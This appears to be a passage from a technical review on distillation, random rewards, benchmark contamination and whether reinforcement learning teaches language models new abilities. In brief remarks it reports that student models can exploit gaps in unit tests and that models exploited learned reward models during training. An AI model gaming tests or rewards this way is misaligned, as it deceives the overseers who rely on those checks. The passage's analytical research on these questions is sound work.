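Web pages are the hardest source to avoid. People have posted chatbot answers online since late 2022, so a model pretrained on recent web text has probably been trained on some. Filtering pages for quality may raise the share of these answers by favouring text that reads like them. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ranked web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat, the source of Zephyr's GPT-3.5 dialogues. Pages ranked near the top could appear up to seven times in the training data.

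Developers also add model-written text on purpose. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code, all generated by Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Rephrasing probably passes on less of a teacher's knowledge than answering questions does, because the facts come from the original page. But some of the rephrasing turned pages into question-and-answer pairs, which are close to demonstrations.

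Olmo 3 received much of its synthetic text in midtraining, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining and uses more carefully chosen data. Its developers published the sources of all 100 billion tokens used in this stage.

| Midtraining material for Olmo 3 | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 |
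| Synthetic written reasoning | 8.3 |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 |
| Web pages, academic PDFs and other code | 42.4 |

The written reasoning includes 1.87 billion tokens from QwQ and about 0.25 billion from Google's Gemini. The instructions include the Tülu 3 demonstrations, some of which GPT-4o wrote. Five billion tokens of the synthetic text come from Flan, an older collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, rather than from a strong teacher. Ettinger and colleagues included reasoning and instructions partly to prepare the base model for later training, including that of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. RL-Zero had already been trained on about 400,000 documents of QwQ's reasoning before it received its first reward.

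A run can also start from a checkpoint that has already been fine-tuned, as the Tülu 3 experiment on delta learning did. Such checkpoints are sometimes still called "base" models. For example, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, among its unmodified base models.

### How reinforcement learning gets the credit

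Clay and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how a copied behaviour can look as if a reward created it. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, never learned it. Models first fine-tuned on the quotation learned it quickly, while models trained to avoid it failed to learn it.

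The fine-tuned models learned the quotation from the demonstrations, and the reward then made them produce it more often. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning would wrongly conclude that they had learned it from the reward. Reinforcement learning can do more when the reward is more informative. When the team gave partial credit for outputs closer to the target, models could learn outputs they had almost never produced before.

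Teacher answers in the base model's training data can also distort a comparison between RLHF and the matched demonstration baseline, even though both models start from the same base. If the base model was already trained on the teacher's answers, fine-tuning on more of them may add little, while reinforcement learning can still make the model use what it learned from them more often. RLHF would then appear to outperform imitation, even though the model had first learned those skills from the teacher's answers.

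### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives striking evidence that a reward can get too much credit for a model's improvement, using rewards that carried no useful information. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, changing only what earned a reward. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model initially scored 49.4%.

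| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the rewards reflected correct answers, and the Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

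#### Existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training on spurious rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. If the model had used code for every problem at its existing accuracy, its score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9% without any new mathematical knowledge.

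Changing the prompt produced a similar gain. The untrained model scored 64.4% when the team made it begin each answer by saying that it would use Python. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that does it well. But Python use does not explain all of the gain from rewarding wrong answers, which worked as well as before on MATH-500 when the team withheld rewards from answers containing Python.

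It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so random rewards should favour no answer in the long run. In the revised version of the paper, the explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96 but only from 0.010 to 0.012, so habits that are already common have more room to grow.

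Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the main training signal. Performance often improved when they turned clipping off.

#### Benchmark contamination

The base model's training data may also include the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark published after Qwen2.5.

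Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily raised its score, while random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably raise it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

The official chat template, which puts fixed wording and markers around each question, also inflated the apparent gain by considerably lowering the base model's starting accuracy. Much of the later improvement only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template.

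#### Model strength, or a teacher's reasoning

Chen and colleagues think contamination cannot be the main explanation, because random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. Its gains with clipping were comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be just as contaminated, gained less.

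They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers to a prompt are correct, the credit that correct answers lose, compared with accurate rewards, averages

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This could explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, because random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however many of the answers are correct.

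The Llama model that improved with random rewards had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while ordinary Llama models got worse. Chen and colleagues treat it as a stronger model, but the random rewards may instead have brought out reasoning it learned from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

#### What changes during midtraining

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding where in training the effect begins in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

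| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Not reported | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | Not reported | 26.8 |

Random rewards started to work very early in midtraining, but not reliably. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point gain produced most of it. This instability makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, who found no dependable gain on clean problems.

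The difference came partly from the model itself, not just from the answers it wrote. When the team trained the last two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, the midtraining checkpoint gained more. When both trained on answers written by the midtraining checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9.

OLMo 2's midtraining concentrated on mathematics, and Olmo 3's mix includes some of the same synthetic mathematics. The timing therefore fits the idea that model-written solutions make a base model easier to improve, but does not prove it, because midtraining also added other high-quality text and Mao and colleagues did not test each kind of data separately.

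*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can sharpen a useful habit when all the prompts are mathematical, but make a model's output more random when the prompts are broad. On any of these accounts, a large gain can come from what the model learned in pretraining, but none of the experiments establishes how much of that came from text written by a stronger model.

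### Detecting a teacher from the student's output

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of a teacher in the student. The simplest trace is an identity leak, in which a model says that another company made it. A leak is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because ChatGPT transcripts on the web can also cause it. The absence of a leak also proves little, because a developer who copies deliberately can remove such statements from the data.

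Writing style is harder to remove. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep some of their teacher's grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and that these can help identify the teacher. A trained classifier can also identify the teacher, as in the preference leakage study, but only among the teachers it was trained on.

Other tests use a comparison model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The test needs only the models' answers to queries, and it uses unrelated models as controls. It is useful when a run may have started from someone else's checkpoint. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) looks for a teacher's influence by comparing a student with its base model. The method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025)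 traces the origin of individual sentences in a student's reasoning, and can to some extent distinguish the real teacher from a wrong candidate.

The base model works as a reference when distillation was a separate step after pretraining. If the pretraining data contained the teacher's answers, the base model already has the same traces of the teacher, and subtracting its results would hide them.

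A teacher's developer can also plant a watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's word choices. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher. A test for the watermark detected it in 79.2% of the student's texts with one teacher and 81.1% with another. It wrongly flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark. At these error rates, a mistake about the student would be unlikely if dozens of its texts were checked. But these students had just been trained only on the teacher's text. The watermark would presumably be harder to detect in a base model trained on the same text among trillions of other tokens, and the test can't work if the teacher had no watermark.

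### What companies say about rivals copying their models

Companies can also look for copying in their own usage records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described distillation as a common and legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but objected to competitors using it without permission.

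In June, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but it released Qwen2.5-Math almost two years before the accusation, so the accusation is not evidence about the source of that model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, cites early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%.

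These are one company's allegations about how much text its competitors collected. They do not show how much of that text went into a particular model, or at what stage of training. DeepSeek's statement about its web data is more useful for interpreting a specific run because it describes the base model that the run started from.

### Controls for hidden demonstrations

| Control | What it can show | Main weakness |
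|---|---|---|
| Base model with published training data | Which teachers' answers the model has read | Web pages may still contain unlabelled chatbot text |
| Base model older than the teacher | That the teacher's answers were not in pretraining | Old models may be too weak to improve |
| Random rewards | How much of the gain needs no information about correctness | Results vary widely between runs |
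| Several model families | Whether the gain depends on one family's pretraining | Different families may have read the same text |
| Better prompts for the untrained model | Whether the model already had the skill | A failed prompt does not prove that the skill was missing |

Fully open models allow the most direct check, because anyone can search their training data for a teacher's answers. That data can still include them, as Olmo 3's does. Researchers can also use a model that predates the teacher, such as one from the Pythia series, which Swamy and colleagues used for their summarisation experiments. Pythia's pretraining text dates from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. However, a model needs some ability before rewards can improve it, and OLMo 2's earliest checkpoints barely responded even to correct rewards.

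A random-reward run is easy to add, but it needs several seeds. On MATH-500, it would have shown researchers that only 7.7 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 29.1 points depended on rewarding correct answers. A run that shows no gain is less informative, because a model can fail to improve with random rewards even when reinforcement learning could bring out a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues found that random rewards did not improve Olmo 3, although its midtraining data contained reasoning from several teachers. Mao and colleagues did find gains in some late midtraining checkpoints of the 7B version, but on their own arithmetic problems. On the OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining, random rewards also did little, while correct rewards raised the score by almost 80 points.

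Testing several model families reduces the risk that a result reflects only the peculiarities of Qwen. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with correct rewards substantially improved a diverse range of base models, and argues that the gains went beyond choosing better among answers they could already give. Qwen's peculiarities are therefore unlikely to explain every success, though this does not rule out the possibility that all the families had already been trained on teacher text.

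A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model with different prompts. Developers can try it without a chat template and with few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. A developer who tested the untrained model with only the default prompt could have mistaken a gain of that size for the effect of reinforcement learning.

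To measure a teacher's hidden contribution directly, a developer would have to remove its answers and repeat the training. The Olmo team's small-scale test for new datasets could be adapted for this. The team trains one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. With the teacher's text as the dataset, running the same reinforcement learning on both copies would show how much of the final score depends on that text. The web-only copy would still have been trained on any chatbot answers in the original pretraining data, so the difference in scores would probably understate the total contribution of teachers.

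## Test beds with checkable answers

A program that compares final answers, runs unit tests or verifies proofs gives no credit for style, so it avoids most of the problems with model evaluators. It can also score answers that are better than anything the teacher could write. Tasks checked this way provide the strongest evidence that training on a reward can make a model better than its demonstrations, but researchers have long disputed whether the model gains new abilities or only uses its existing ones more reliably.

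### What a test bed needs

To show that feedback took a model past its demonstrations, an experiment has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The score does not depend on the teacher | A student that writes like the teacher scores well even if its answers are no better |
| The demonstrations have a known, limited quality | Better demonstrations hidden in the training data produce the gain, and feedback gets the credit |
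| The test leaves room above the teacher | Every student ends up near the ceiling, and feedback seems to add nothing |
| The student can use that room | A student too weak to improve makes feedback look useless in general |
| The test problems are new to the student | Recalled answers look like a new ability |

The third and fourth failures are easy to overlook because they produce a null result. If the teacher scores 97.3% on MATH-500, as DeepSeek-R1 does, its students can outscore it by less than three points. As an example of weak students, *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts at reinforcement learning on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their scores on the AIME contest did not improve meaningfully. If the developers had stopped there, they might have concluded that the method did not work.

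There are plenty of math problems to test on, but most tests check only the final answer, which a model can reach by bad reasoning. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning answered 48.0% of 50 hard problems correctly at least once over many attempts, but produced a valid chain of reasoning for only 16.0%. Published problems also tend to have published solutions, so we can't be sure how good the demonstrations are or whether the test problems are new to the model. Problems from new contests are more likely to be unseen, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year.

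Coding problems are harder to pass by luck because a program has to satisfy every unit test. The tests can still miss errors, and a student model may learn to exploit those gaps during training. In formal proof, a checker such as Lean accepts an answer only if every step follows, so a lucky guess can't pass. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Human-written formal proofs are also scarce, and developers often supplement them with proofs by strong models, which makes the demonstrations hard to cap.

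Games and generated puzzles come closest to meeting all five conditions. The rules determine the score, the developer can choose how good the demonstrations are, and a generator can produce unlimited new problems. But skill at a puzzle may not carry over to other tasks.

### Capping the demonstrations

A clean experiment starts with a teacher whose limits the developer sets, such as a puzzle solver that stops after a fixed number of steps. One copy of the student trains only on the teacher's solutions. A second copy starts from the first and then trains on the same problems with a reward for correct answers. Both copies then attempt held-out problems that the teacher fails, at the same temperatures and with the same number of attempts. The imitation-only copy is essential because, as the rating-capped chess models showed, a model can outperform its demonstrators through imitation alone.

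Suppose the teacher solves 600 of 1,000 held-out problems. Of the other 400, the imitation-only copy of the student solves 20 (5%) and the reward-trained copy solves 120 (30%). The reward therefore adds 25 percentage points on problems the teacher failed to solve.

If the teacher's answers vary, the developer has to be careful about which problems to count as the teacher's failures, because a teacher with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. Chance can also make the student look better than it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a method called RL-Replace had solved at least once in 16 attempts, while the base model and the ordinary RL model had failed every time. RL-Replace's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those attempts, but 3.6% with 256 samples.

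*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) came close to the clean design using Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Twelve simple search programs generated 500,000 demonstrations, including dead ends, and about 57% of the demonstrations reached the target. The student was a small transformer trained from scratch on this data, so it could not have learned a stronger teacher's answers in pretraining.

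A model trained only to imitate the search programs solved 51.3% of new problems, slightly less than the programs' average. A model trained only on clean, optimal solutions solved 25.7%, although it had seen far more correct solutions. The team then improved the first model in two ways, by repeated SFT on its own correct answers and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches. The improved models solved 36% of the problems that the programs had failed to solve, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

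No demonstration contained a solution to those last problems, so the models could not have copied one. But the hard problems came from the training set, so solving them is weaker evidence than solving held-out problems. The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, since one of the two methods was repeated SFT on filtered answers. A fair measure of the gain would give the imitation-only model as many attempts at the same problems.

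Later experiments control the content of the demonstrations even more tightly. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), for example, uses invented functions that transform text strings. The experimenters choose exactly which functions and combinations of functions appear in SFT and in reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it had no demonstrations that could cap its performance. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised this to 86.7%.

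The score did not depend on a teacher, and the test left plenty of room for improvement. But the base model had been trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so the run does not show how much a model could learn without strong demonstrations. DeepSeek also ran a cleaner test on the base model Qwen2-Math-7B. It came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have copied a reasoning model's long solutions, though it may have been trained on other kinds of model-written answers. After about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This success also suggests that DeepSeek's earlier 7B attempt failed because the model lacked mathematical ability, and not just because it was small.

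Demonstrations initially made the larger model worse at mathematics. In the first stage of DeepSeek-R1's own training, a few thousand examples of readable reasoning raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from R1-Zero's 46.6 to 71.7, but lowered its score on AIME, a mathematics test, from R1-Zero's 77.9 to 59.0. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the dataset, and later stages recovered the loss.

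#### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

The same paper compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and the other through SFT alone, on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
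|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Copying the teacher beat applying reinforcement learning to the small model on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4, but on these tests style doesn't affect the score. For a developer with a small model and access to a much stronger one, imitation was clearly the better first step. However, much of the teacher's skill came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison is partly between training a small model with rewards and training a large one with rewards, then having the small model copy its answers.

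DeepSeek did not test reinforcement learning after SFT on its distilled models, though it expected a substantial further gain. Later work has mostly found such a gain. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, for example, GLM-5.2's student outscored its teacher on CL-bench only after SFT and then reinforcement learning, and it still scored below its teacher on the everyday tasks of CL-bench Life (9.1 against 12.3). A language model graded both tests, which is a less independent check than a unit test.

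Both approaches in DeepSeek's comparison have also become more efficient. Verma notes that DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, reportedly beat the R1-Zero recipe on AIME in half the steps, so direct reinforcement learning can probably exceed the 47.0 in the table. For imitation, Verma cites a Qwen team report that on-policy distillation reached a frontier mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed.

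### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that it now solves on the first attempt problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, then

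$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score is the average over all problems. In practice, evaluators draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the unbiased estimate $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

The invented example below has four problems.

| Problem | Chance per answer before RL | Chance per answer after RL | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
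| B | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| C | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| D | 0.01% | 20% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Average | 8.5% | 27.5% | 75.3% | 50.0% |

Reinforcement learning more than triples the score on a single attempt but lowers pass@256 by a third. The model no longer solves two problems that it used to solve given enough attempts. It now solves one that it would almost never have solved before, but the average doesn't show this gain.

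#### The case that reinforcement learning adds nothing new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They compared models from several families with their reinforcement-trained versions, at values of $k$ up to 1,024. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

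Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in code, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

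The team also argues that the trained model's reasoning was already among the base model's most likely answers. This is the weakest part of the case because the analysis used only two AIME problems.

By contrast, a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a student new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning makes better use of those the student already has. They limit this conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or multi-turn tasks might change it. Their mathematics runs also started from pretrained models without SFT, so those results do not directly show what a reward adds to a student already trained on demonstrations.

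#### Why a falling score can hide a gain

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that ordinary reinforcement learning is almost certain to lower pass@256, whatever else the model learns. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already 1 to about 14 decimal places. More practice on the problem cannot raise it, but can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. The model may then lose approaches that it was using to solve other problems.

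Their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team instead updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is direct evidence that the usual choice of training problems causes much of the decline.

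The team also found problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts but that became solvable during ordinary training. Chance could explain some of these, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar account of the losses, in which reinforcement learning helps when a model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but rare, as with problems B and C above.

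### Problems the starting model never solves

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a test around problems that the student could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The language and these puzzles were new, so no base model's training data could have contained solutions.

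Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, since GRPO learns from differences in reward and every answer scored zero. The team then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress soon stalled, with fully correct programs still well below 1% of answers, but the model had improved enough for the next stage to work. When the team switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

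This is hard to describe as making an existing skill more reliable. But the partial credit was essential, and not every task offers it. The experiment also had no teacher, so it shows that rewards can teach a skill without demonstrations, but not whether copying a few hundred correct programs would have taught it faster. Transfer was also limited. On a separate task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some combinations of familiar features. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a ball's path repeats exactly.

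*AuXSpec* (2026) is more relevant to the question of imitation because it compares a model after SFT with the same model after further reinforcement learning. The 27B model learned to write formal specifications for programs, which a computer checks by running them. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 85.7% after SFT and 96.3% after reinforcement learning. The final model reached 88.2% with only eight attempts. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model never solved and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

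The gap between the final model and the SFT model narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, because the final model had few unsolved problems left, but the SFT model might have caught up further with thousands of attempts. Both models answered at a temperature of 0.6, which limited the variety of the SFT model's attempts.

Some other claims of new abilities have weaker evidence. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. An agent could get the same result just by becoming eight times as efficient, so sixteen attempts are too few to show a new ability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective to give more weight to hard problems. The resulting model solved every problem that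 the base model and a GRPO-trained model solved. It also solved three more, which is an encouraging but small gain.

#### Combining skills that the student already has

Whether reinforcement learning adds something may depend on what SFT has already taught. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studied a task that requires combining information in the prompt with memorised facts. When SFT had taught the component skills well but separately, reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them, and its lead over the SFT model persisted at large $k$, up to 512 attempts. When SFT had instead trained the model on the combined task without teaching the components well, the SFT model caught up within 32 attempts.

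Mathematics offers some support. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and tested models on chains of three. A 4B model trained this way averaged 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over single attempts, so they could also reflect fewer slips in a long calculation.

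Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, addressed that concern by tracking the structure of each solution in Countdown. Reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and with unseen arrangements of operations. One kind of lopsided arrangement stayed difficult even with no more steps than the others.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved the student's performance on isolated mathematical skills but often failed to improve its performance on problems that combined them. On problems that required a strategy the student had never used, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

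### What released models gained

Designed experiments show what reinforcement learning can do under favourable conditions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 publicly released models with the models they started from to find out what it usually does. All 20 starting models already reasoned at length, largely because they had learned from stronger models, so the study measures what reinforcement learning adds after imitation.

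The study splits each gain in accuracy into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit. Reliability means being right more often among finished answers. Reach covers problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus those the trained model lost in the same way. On physics problems, at the length limit used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

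Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Most of these successes were luck, since the starting models could solve the problems with more samples or the trained models could not solve them again. Only five were real differences. The definition of reach is strict, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. The main physics set also left out problems that another model, with 8B parameters, never solved, which limits how much reach could appear. But the result was similar on 671 physics problems without that filter.

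The length limit can therefore make a trained model look more capable than it is, and so can the prompt. In *Steepest Paths First*, reinforcement learning seemed to add a lot at large $k$ when the prompt suppressed the model's usual reasoning. Most of the difference disappeared when the starting model could reason in its normal format.

Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive in the first reinforcement learning checkpoints and active by the end. Both could be right, since they examined different things, and a new internal feature doesn't necessarily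 let a model solve a new problem.

The usual recipes seem mainly to make a model more reliable, but reinforcement learning can sometimes do more. Those cases tend to involve an unfamiliar task, partial credit, or training that concentrates on problems the model fails. Greater reliability is still a gain over imitation for anyone who needs one correct answer and has no program to pick it out of 256 attempts.

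### New results in mathematics

AI systems now solve mathematics problems that no human had solved. A model that solves such a problem cannot have copied a finished solution, so its output goes beyond the demonstrations people could have given it.

These results are much weaker evidence of where the ability came from. A developer who wanted to trace it to feedback training would have to compare the model with a copy that had the same pretraining and demonstrations but no rewards. A larger base model, better demonstrations, more computing time per problem or a search over many attempts could each account for part of the success. A model trained by imitation can also combine methods that no single author had combined, as the experiments by Abreu and colleagues showed on a small scale.

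### What a checker leaves unknown about human preferences

Success with checkable rewards doesn't show that training on human preferences can do the same. A checker can confirm a correct answer that no person could have written. People can reward only what they recognise as better, and a reward model learns an imperfect version of their judgement, which a student can exploit. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit learned rewards during long training. It later added preference-based rewards to R1's training, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for the same reason. RLHF may therefore not reproduce the results of training for thousands of steps with a reliable checker.

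Solving problems with checkable answers is also a different skill from winning preference comparisons. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME but had a length-controlled win rate of only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers. DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, which included preference rewards, raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% but its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The larger gain might reflect more helpful answers or answers better suited to a language model judge, and unit tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

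## Test beds where quality is a matter of judgement

RLHF is most useful for tasks with no answer key, such as summaries, stories, medical advice and research plans. On these tasks it is also hardest to show that a student has surpassed its teacher, because somebody has to judge which answer is better. Models trained with RLHF have beaten human demonstrations since 2020, and on some tests models now beat the work of experienced professionals. But the demonstrations in the early experiments were often poor, and the recent comparisons with experts don't show which part of training produced the result. Experiments that use a strong model in place of the expert offer more control, but a detailed one from May 2026 left out the baseline needed to show whether feedback did better than copying.

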